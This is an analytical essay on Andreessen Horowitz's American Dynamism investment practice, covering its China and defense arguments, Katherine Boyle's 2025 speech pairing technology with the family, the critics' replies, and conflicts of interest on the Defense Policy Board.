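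Ulevitch has good evidence that the dependence is real. By late 2025 China had put three of the firm's companies on its "unreliable entities list," which barred them from buying Chinese batteries. But his reasoning is hard to limit, because nearly everything is an input to something the military uses. It shows that a battery factory could matter to national security, but not that the factory will earn venture returns or that buying from Japan or South Korea would be any less safe. In a November 2026 article, which Farrell summarizes in *Public Writing*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan argue that governments once ignored chokepoints in supply chains but now focus on little else, and that this search for security will end in calamity.

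The practice sometimes overstates how far behind America is. a16z's *American Dynamism Summit 2026* (2026) says the United States once led in 60 of 64 critical technologies and now leads in 7, with China ahead in the other 57. These figures match the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker, which counts highly cited research papers. Papers are an early sign of strength, but America could trail in papers on a technology and still have the leading companies and the best products.

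### A company against a superpower

Matt Cronin's *Republic Reforged* (2025) presents the fullest political version of the China argument. Cronin argues that Chinese companies, backed by subsidies, espionage and state lawyers, pursue market share more than profit, and that "no company can stand against a superpower." He cites shipbuilding, solar panels and rare earth processing as industries that America lost this way. His model for a response is William Knudsen, the head of General Motors, who went to work for Franklin Roosevelt in 1940 and persuaded him to change procurement rules so that arms production would be profitable.

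Cronin proposes five steps:

- grants, tax breaks and lighter regulation for vital industries
- trade barriers against state-backed Chinese firms
- more competition and fixed-price contracts in defense
- a trading bloc of allies, with faster arms exports to them
- public acceptance of business leaders who serve in government

Some of Cronin's evidence is weaker than it looks. He quotes the Chinese government admitting, in a case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court, that it controls certain industries. The case appears to be the vitamin C price-fixing suit, in which the Chinese companies used state control as their legal defense, so Beijing had a reason to exaggerate it. Cronin also says that China allows more competition among its arms makers than America does. If so, state coordination only partly explains China's output.

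Cronin's essay is also hard to reconcile with Boyle's. In 2022 she called startups the only way to renewal, while Cronin says private companies will lose without the state. His view seems more accurate for batteries and ships, where a rival government is willing to sell at a loss for years.

Andreessen disagrees with both of them about China as a model. When people say America should be more like China, he asks, "what if we become more like us?" He grants that central direction works for making a billion phones, but thinks freedom to experiment won the Cold War and would win again. Horowitz adds that the government should set rules and incentives, as it did when it promised to buy chips for the moon program. This approach could cover most of Cronin's list, but it fits less well with Boyle's request that officials choose five companies.

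### AI and the missing finish line

In *American credulity, American dynamism*, Keil (2026), a partner in the practice, shifts the focus of the contest with China from factories to AI. He starts with Japan, whose economy grew by 6.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1990 and frightened many Americans. He argues that America came out ahead without having to beat Japan at making cars, because it took the early internet more seriously and spent about 1.1 percent of GDP on it from 1997 to 2001. He tells similar stories about Sputnik and the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project employed some 130,000 people, while its military head estimated that the German effort had about 30. Keil sees AI as the equivalent technology today and concludes that America will win if it believes in it.

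Keil is right that a new technology can make an old lead irrelevant. But he chose three bets that paid off, and a fair test would also include expensive bets that failed. He also leaves out the collapse of Japan's property and stock bubble around 1990, which most economists would consider central. And the bomb and the moon landing were government programs, so they are odd evidence for a thesis about startups.

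Another objection is that nobody has defined winning. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (2026) contrasts the AI race with the race to the moon, which ended when someone got there. It describes the AI race as a call for endless investment with "no clear condition for what counts as a win." Fang doubts that China is running the same race, because close observers of its policy think Beijing cares more about self-sufficiency and spreading AI through its industries than about building superintelligence first.

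A defender could answer that the Cold War had no finish line either, and that staying ahead was still worthwhile. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how much to spend or what risks to accept. Keil concludes that no lead is ever safe, a view that would justify the same mobilization whether America is behind or far ahead. Horowitz (2026), in *Why Are We Here?*, wants America to win "the next 100 years of technology," starting with AI and crypto, two fields in which his firm invests heavily.

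### What the practice added and what receded

*Investing in American Dynamism* (Ulevitch and Boyle, 2022) listed nine sectors at the launch. In October 2026 the practice's page at a16z still listed all of them except transportation. Other descriptions from 2026 are narrower. Boyle's a16z biography lists aerospace, defense, manufacturing and critical infrastructure, and an a16z post about the firm's growth fund lists defense, manufacturing, energy, infrastructure and space. The summit announcement adds batteries, motors, chemicals, materials and mining.

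American Dynamism therefore now includes energy, infrastructure and raw materials. Housing and education remain on the official list but have nearly disappeared from everything else. The practice page links to dozens of recent posts on subjects such as munitions, submarines, nuclear reactors and police drones, but hardly any on homes or schools. The practice is still active in public safety, mainly through Flock Safety.

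This is a large change from 2022, when Boyle told Noahpinion that the "slow sectors" were "in some ways the real focus of where we're investing." Asked what excited her most, she began with a company that widened access to alternatives to ordinary public schools. The focus probably changed because defense has one enormous customer with a growing budget and a war to learn from, while schools and housing depend on thousands of school districts and zoning boards that each make their own decisions. But batteries and drones will do little to lower the cost of a home or a school.

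### Two predictions

Boyle made two predictions to Noahpinion in mid-2022 that can now be checked. The first was that private capital would leave defense if production contracts did not come within 18 months. That deadline fell around the end of 2023, about the same time as the one in her tweet. In May 2022, Gevalt (2022) had already disputed this warning in *Fear Not the Demise of Venture Capital Funding for Defense*.

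Venture investment in American defense startups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion, according to Crunchbase data that Fang cites, and PitchBook estimated that deals reached a record in 2025. Investment grew even as venture firms struggled to raise money themselves. Their new funds shrank by about 70 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to figures in Axios.

The contracts grew much more slowly. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, an industry association, found that the top 100 venture-backed defense companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. Roughly half of that budget goes to contracts, so these companies' share of contract money is at most about 2 percent. Fang also reports that they have raised over $70 billion privately and received $29 billion in federal awards. Those must be running totals, since $29 billion in one year would far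 exceed 1 percent of the budget.

So the condition in Boyle's warning mostly came true, but investors stayed. There were exceptions. According to the summit announcement, Anduril won its first program of record within three years of its founding, and Saronic, which makes autonomous ships, did so in slightly less time. But *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that the strongest companies now get production orders and then stall before winning a lasting line in the budget. In July CNAS warned that the gap between the capital these firms need and the demand the government has funded can be "dangerously wide." Boyle may have been right about the danger but too early, since investors who pay for factories in expectation of orders can still leave if the orders do not come.

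She also predicted that every venture firm would have an American Dynamism practice, just as every firm then had an interest in crypto, games or business software. Venture firms have moved in that direction, though not all of them have such a practice. In August 2024, Y Combinator, the startup program behind Airbnb and DoorDash, backed its first weapons company, a maker of low-cost anti-ship missiles. But most of the imitation has been in defense, and few firms seem to have taken up schools and housing.

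Boyle's firm, a16z, has kept its American Dynamism practice at about 8 percent of the money it raises. The practice's fund was $600 million in 2024 and had nearly doubled by January 2026, but the firm's total raise also doubled, from $7.2 billion. A reporter at Fortune (2026) had expected more, given how popular defense technology was. The 8 percent figure slightly understates the firm's commitment, because a16z raised a separate fund for hardware in August 2026, and its announcement names Ulevitch among the partners with hardware experience.

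### The thesis or the war?

Investors began putting money into defense companies before the essay or the invasion. Boyle said in January 2022 that these companies had attracted extraordinary amounts of capital over the previous five years, and Anduril, founded in 2017, must have won its first program of record by about 2020. The war then changed opinion much more than the essay did, as Boyle herself says.

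Money and attention went mostly to defense and the industries that supply it, rather than spreading across all nine of the thesis's original sectors. This also suggests that war and rivalry with China mattered more than the thesis itself. Other causes probably helped too. Fang suggests that consumer internet companies had run short of big ideas, and one reader of Farrell's newsletter argued that investors turned back to government money when interest rates rose in late 2022.

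The thesis did supply a name, a dedicated fund and an argument that was ready when the war came. In late 2022 the Silicon Valley Defense Group repeated Boyle's warning in a post whose title included her advice to "pick winners." The group also asked, in *From Ukraine to RNDF*, what would have happened if private investors had already pulled out before the invasion. That is a reasonable point in favor of early investors like Boyle, whose companies existed when the demand came.

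### Critics of the turn, and the replies

William Hartung and Ben Freeman, of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, criticize the new defense firms in their book *The Trillion Dollar War Machine* (2025). They see a new militarism advancing without adequate safeguards. They worry that companies with a financial stake in a larger arms budget also promote the fear of China that justifies it, and press for speed even though testing and oversight protect soldiers and taxpayers. Boyle's procurement argument partly addresses this, since the old contractors produced plenty of waste under heavy oversight. Still, a reform could speed up buying without weakening testing.

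Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is more sympathetic. He sees close cooperation between the military and private industry as a source of American power, and he worries about production. In 2023 he estimated that the United States would run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week of war over Taiwan. His estimate supports the practice's case for more factories better than its count of 57 technologies does, because it concerns weapons the country would need, though it does not show that startups should build them.

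In American Affairs' *No Exit Opportunities* (2024), the political scientist Farrell argues that Silicon Valley has mistaken its business model for a theory of world politics. In that theory, founders are the heroes of history and anyone who frustrates them is an enemy of progress. He mainly criticizes Andreessen, Thiel and the investor Balaji Srinivasan, but Boyle's 2023 speech fits his description quite well. It lists suspicion of builders among the ways to lose a war, which leaves little room for a citizen who supports the country but distrusts a particular company.

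Farrell sees real idealism in this, not just cynicism, and he thinks idealism makes it harder to notice when one's ideals match one's investments. In Programmable Mutter's *Silicon Valley and the Second American Century*, he writes that the industry used to promise a better world for everyone and now promises to make the world safe for America. He does not know how much the industry is adapting to events and how much it is driving them.

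Andreessen has admitted to self-interest when he advocates for startups. Horowitz says allies need American technology because they must now defend themselves, and that selling to this larger market also improves the companies' economics. Both reasons can be true, and a policy that enriches its advocates may still be good. But their firm would profit from a larger military market whether or not its account of the Chinese threat is accurate, so its confidence in that account is weak evidence for it.

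## 2025 to 2026: the family, the Trump coalition and the dispute among conservatives

In her 2023 speech to defense investors, Boyle counted the decline of religion among the ways America could lose to its enemies. On February 24, 2025, five weeks into Donald Trump's second term, she devoted a speech to the family at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. Tablet magazine published it as "The Great Tech–Family Alliance." In the opening lines, which also appear on RealClearBooks, she praised Trump's inaugural address for celebrating technology after "years of denigration by Washington."

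### The state as the family's rival

Boyle's central claim is that "all of history is a war between the family and the state." The journalist Gil Duran quotes the speech at length in *Tech Elites vs. Government*, a hostile post on The Nerd Reich. She seems to reason that authoritarian regimes attack the family first because rulers resent its independent authority. Her examples include the Soviet Union's removal of Christian imagery, China's one-child policy, and the crucifixion, in which a mother watches the state kill her son. She also describes the family's decline in the twentieth century, as industry drew parents out of the home and two world wars killed millions while making governments stronger.

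She then asks technology companies to choose between allying with the state, as she thinks the biggest ones did by censoring posts during the pandemic, and allying with "decentralized authority." She calls the family the greatest example of such authority and says the early internet had the same spirit. Her model is the Cold War conservative movement, in which business owners, social conservatives and foreign policy hawks worked together because they all opposed communism. The new coalition would join "the transhumanists of Silicon Valley" with "a MAHA mother in Missouri", meaning a supporter of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again movement.

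Boyle's history is selective. Private manufacturers, not governments, pulled most parents into factories, and Duran points out that democratic governments responded with child labor laws and safety rules. He also mentions the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education and helped them buy homes. At one point Boyle says that the family's greatest enemy is authoritarianism. That claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't show that families and the state are generally at war, which she needs to show to cast the American government as the family's enemy.

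### Remote work, Etsy and AI tutors

Boyle's practical proposals are more modest than her account of history. Mother Jones (2026) quotes her as saying that remote work would give mothers more time at home and that online marketplaces such as Etsy let a mother earn money "while her child naps from the school parking lot." She also expected technology to make education cheaper, mainly through AI tutors for every child. She wanted influencers to make motherhood high-status and thought one influencer could change behavior more than "the smartest tax policies."

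The case for AI tutors rests on a 1984 finding by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Pupils with individual tutors scored about two standard deviations higher than pupils in ordinary classes, so the average tutored pupil did better than about 98 percent of those in classes. Later studies have mostly found smaller gains, and Bloom's tutors were human. Still, even a small gain would be worth having if it cost almost nothing, especially for families that could never afford a human tutor. Boyle returned to the subject in April 2026 in a16z's *Building Agents at Home*, where she and a colleague interviewed Jesse Genet, who runs 11 AI agents while homeschooling four young children. Genet is a startup founder, so her success is weak evidence of what most parents could manage.

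Remote work fits the speech less well, because the state is not the main obstacle to it. Duran notes that most of the opposition comes from employers, and that Elon Musk has called remote work "morally wrong." Trump had also ordered federal employees back to their offices a month before Boyle spoke.

### Can an ally of the family sell to the state?

Duran thinks the speech contradicts Boyle's business, because many of her companies make weapons and surveillance equipment for the government. He told Mother Jones that it was "extremely bizarre" for her to call the state the family's enemy when American Dynamism is about partnering with what he considers an authoritarian administration.

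On one reading, the two fit together. Families need a capable state to defend coastlines and launch satellites, but they can raise and teach their own children and do not need officials to decide what they may read. A state can therefore be strong within a narrow range of duties, and a company can sell missiles to the Pentagon and tutoring to parents without contradiction. Deterring China would also protect families from a government that once limited how many children people could have.

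Boyle's other statements that year mostly support this reading. In April 2025 she discussed the speech on The Dynamist, a podcast whose summary says American Dynamism aims to empower the family "rather than centralizing state control." Two months later, according to the team that Ulevitch and Boyle run, she talked on another podcast about how technology can help rebuild trust in government. She would have little reason to rebuild that trust if she wanted the state to wither away.

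Two parts of Boyle's investment practice are hard to reconcile with her argument about the family. She says in the speech that war strengthens states and destroys families, an uncomfortable belief for a defense investor. She can answer that her companies prevent wars, if deterrence works. Flock Safety is harder to explain, because policing is a proper duty of the state on almost any view, yet the company's cameras let the police track ordinary families. When Texas authorities used the network to search for a woman after an abortion, they were looking into the kind of private matter that Boyle wants the state to stay out of.

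### Four replies in The New Atlantis

*The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, co-hosted the event at AEI. Its editor, Ari Schulman, asked Boyle on stage why she blamed the state when social conservatives had spent about fifteen years blaming technology. According to the journal's article *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, she replied that critics worry too much about digital innovation, including AI, and too little about biological innovation, which she said comes from the biotech industry rather than Silicon Valley.

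In that answer, Boyle concedes that some technology threatens the family, but she does not explain why phones and social media would be harmless. The journal then invited Christine Rosen, Patrick Deneen, Nadia Asparouhova and Leah Libresco Sargeant to reply to the speech.

Rosen, a senior fellow at AEI, shares Boyle's worry about biology but not her account of who is responsible. In The New Atlantis, Rosen gives the example of Orchid Health, a Silicon Valley company that sells genetic screening of embryos to parents using in vitro fertilization. She sees this as a new eugenics that private companies sell to willing customers without state coercion. Boyle's distinction between the two industries is also difficult for her own firm, a16z, to maintain because it has a biotechnology fund.

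Rosen then looks at Etsy, where about 86 percent of sellers are women and nearly all work from home, but the average seller makes less than $3,000 a year. She adds that only 26 percent of the shops are successful full-time businesses and that 74 percent eventually fail. Since those figures add up to 100 percent, she may be counting every part-time shop as a failure. The earnings figure is more useful. A few thousand dollars could help a mother who wants extra income from work she does while her child naps, which may be all Boyle meant, but it can't replace a salary.

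Rosen's other main example is Roblox, the online gaming platform. She says a16z invested $150 million in it in 2020, but that was the size of the whole funding round, which a16z led. She quotes a *Guardian* investigation reporting that almost half of Roblox's users were 13 or younger, and argues that the platform keeps children indoors and profits from games they build. Roblox is not part of American Dynamism, so the example doesn't count against the practice. But Boyle was arguing for an alliance between families and the technology industry, and parents would reasonably judge the industry by what their children use.

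Rosen makes a similar point about AI tutors, arguing that the benefits of individual teaching may come partly from a relationship with another person. She also objects to Boyle's praise of "creative destruction," writing that families depend on slow, patient building and are hard to restore once they break down.

Deneen, a political theorist, taught Boyle at Georgetown. His reply, "We need a pro-family state, not an anti-state family," argues that some technologies may have done more to weaken and replace the family than the authoritarian regimes Boyle condemns. This would be difficult to measure, and the harm done by the one-child policy would be hard to exceed. In the United States, though, Deneen is probably closer to the truth, because most American parents deal with their children's phones far more often than with officials who want to override them.

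Deneen also argues that Boyle's remedies depend on the state she denounces. The AI tutors are an example. Boyle said that individual instruction should be "the right of all children in America", and the government would most likely have to pay for children whose parents can't afford it.

Asparouhova, who writes about the technology industry, was more sympathetic than Rosen or Deneen. She welcomed the speech as a parent but thought Boyle had identified the wrong conflict. In a passage that a reader quoted on the discussion site frontpage, she writes that the primary tension is "between individual and collective ambitions." Families and states both ask people to sacrifice for something larger than themselves, which may be why they compete. Technology companies offer talented people a chance to pursue their own vision, and many of her peers fear that children would interrupt their careers.

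TBPN Digest's *Silicon Valley's pro-family rhetoric clashes with the reality of tech's always-on culture* (2025) expands on her essay with examples. Parents who go to the industry's late dinners and networking events may not see their children for a day or two. The digest calls for investors to pay for childcare and to give founders a raise when they hear that a baby is coming.

One reader on frontpage confirmed part of this. She was the main earner in her family, with a two-year-old and another baby on the way. Events in the San Francisco Bay Area had helped her career enormously, she said, but she could no longer attend them without losing time with her child. Another reader thought the trade-off was unavoidable, because people who give all their time to work will usually get further. Even if that is true, investors can reduce the penalty. This is the most useful reply for Boyle's purposes,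 since venture firms could act on it without waiting for the government or a change in the culture.

### Vance and the Defense Policy Board

Boyle was suspicious of the state but not of the people then running it. She had known Vice President J. D. Vance since her time at General Catalyst, and *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that she had hosted a party for his memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, when it came out in 2016.

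Vance spoke at the practice's American Dynamism Summit in 2025. According to Mother Jones, he quoted *Laborem Exercens*, the 1981 encyclical in which Pope John Paul II argued that labor should take priority over capital. Vance said that in a healthy economy technology "enhances rather than supplants the value of labor," and that people were too afraid of AI replacing jobs. The encyclical supports the first statement, which sets a standard for judging technology, but not the second, which predicts that AI will meet that standard. If AI does replace large numbers of workers, Vance's standard would count against it.

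Andreessen gained a formal role the following year, a seat on the Defense Policy Board. Hegseth announced the new board on June 29, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). It has fifteen members, including the chair and vice chair. Hegseth had dismissed the previous members in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge*.

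His firm's stake in the board's decisions is a conflict of interest, and Stanciuc adds that his financial disclosure remains sealed, so outsiders cannot check for specific conflicts. Another board member, Theo Wold, advises Palantir, a Pentagon contractor, according to Noon Post's *Who influences the Pentagon?* (2026). Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, asks whether contractors' interests or an "America First" foreign policy will prevail on the board when the two conflict.

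Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the same problem in 2022 about Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had led two federal advisory bodies on defense technology and AI. In a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, she warned that such boards can give their members an unfair advantage in winning contracts, and reminded him that federal law made him responsible for reviewing members' interests (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). Warren is a Democrat and Austin served in a Democratic administration, so the objection is not just a complaint about Trump.

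The best defense of the appointment is that the board only makes recommendations, and that the Pentagon needs advice from people who understand startups, most of whom invest in them. A member can also step aside when a particular company comes up, but this works better for contracts than for strategy. If the board recommended buying many more cheap drones, a16z's drone makers would gain even if the recommendation named no company. Publishing the disclosures would help others judge the advice, though it would not remove this conflict.

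### Two profiles and a charge of Christian nationalism

Two long profiles introduced Boyle to a wider public in 2025. Emma Green's profile appeared in *The New Yorker* that May under the headline "Building Drones—for the Children?", a fair summary of the puzzle in the AEI speech. Boyle told Green that Vance had been one of "only a handful of people saying these things in 2016 or 2017."

In a *New York Times* profile that October, Julia Black compared Boyle to Phyllis Schlafly, who led the conservative campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment in the 1970s. AlterNet's *Right-wing techqueen launches 'moral crusade' to connect with 'MAGA land'* quotes Black's judgment that Boyle had become "one of the tech world's most reliable conduits to the Trump administration." Black credited Boyle's thesis with inspiring copycat funds and a new language of "patriotic investing." She also reported that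 Boyle sees the country's crisis as spiritual and wants a return to Judeo-Christian values. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute told Black that Boyle's approach was "really appealing to MAGA land."

Duran gave Black the harshest quotation, calling American Dynamism "an idolatry of wealth, nationalism and weaponry" and comparing it to "a Silicon Valley pitch-deck version of Christian nationalism." He repeated the charge in *Andreessen VC Pushes ‘American Dynamism’ Agenda*, where he also complained that Boyle attacks the government while funding weapons for it.

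Christian nationalism usually means the belief that America is a Christian nation and that its government should uphold Christianity. Boyle, a practicing Catholic, does bring her faith into her public arguments. She used the Holy Family as evidence at AEI, and at General Catalyst she invested in Hallow, a prayer app that Mother Jones says has 24 million downloads. But her quoted remarks don't ask the government to promote Christianity, and such a request would fit poorly with a speech that treats the state as the family's enemy. The practice also chooses companies by their business, not their founders' religion. Duran's claims about nationalism and weapons are better supported, since both are openly part of the thesis.

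### The end of the alliance

UnHerd (2025) described two camps of conservatives arguing about technology at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. Dynamists wanted to use new technology to rebuild American industry, while preservationists feared it would undermine human dignity and give technocrats more power. Senator Josh Hawley attacked the tech industry's "post-humanist agenda," and one audience member called AI a bigger threat to the movement than the Chinese Communist Party.

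In summer 2026 an essay in The New Atlantis declared the alliance between technologists and traditionalists dead, saying it had begun and ended in 2025. The essay argues that the two sides disagree about what a person is. It says conservatives hold what the economist Thomas Sowell called a "constrained vision", in which people are finite, belong to particular families and places, and find meaning within those limits, while AI's promoters tend to see the same limits as problems to solve. It describes Boyle's distrust of government as "somewhat dated" and says Palantir's leaders adapted better by calling for close collaboration with the state.

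Some of the essay's evidence is weak. Online gambling, wider access to abortion pills and visas for influencers all have many causes besides the technology industry's influence. The administration's repeated effort to stop states from regulating AI is a better example. Boyle praised decentralized authority, and by that principle the states should decide for themselves.

The essay also describes a meeting with a prominent Silicon Valley investor who promised that AI would create a flood of small businesses. Asked in the hallway afterward what kind, he said AI replacements for call centers. This is only one conversation, but it makes Vance's prediction about jobs less comforting. Ordinary conservatives, though, may be less hostile to AI than the essay implies. Mother Jones cites Pew surveys in which the share of conservatives more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59 percent in 2023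 to 50 percent in late 2025.

The essay also objects to the phrase "national interest," arguing that it has mostly let technology companies do as they like, but that the government can redefine it at any time. Its example is the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic over how far the government could use AI to fight wars and watch citizens. Both sides could claim to be serving the country, the Pentagon because it answers to an elected president, and Anthropic because limits on surveillance protect the public from its own government.

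American Dynamism's usual test does not settle the dispute, because a company can sell to the government or work under heavy regulation and still refuse some of the government's requests. Ulevitch said he could not imagine putting himself in Anthropic's position, and he would in effect let the customer decide. That view is coherent for a defense investor, but it conflicts with Boyle's speech. She told the industry that the gravest threat to families was "a censorious and authoritarian state," and a company that restricts how the state can use AI to watch its citizens is doing roughly what she asked.
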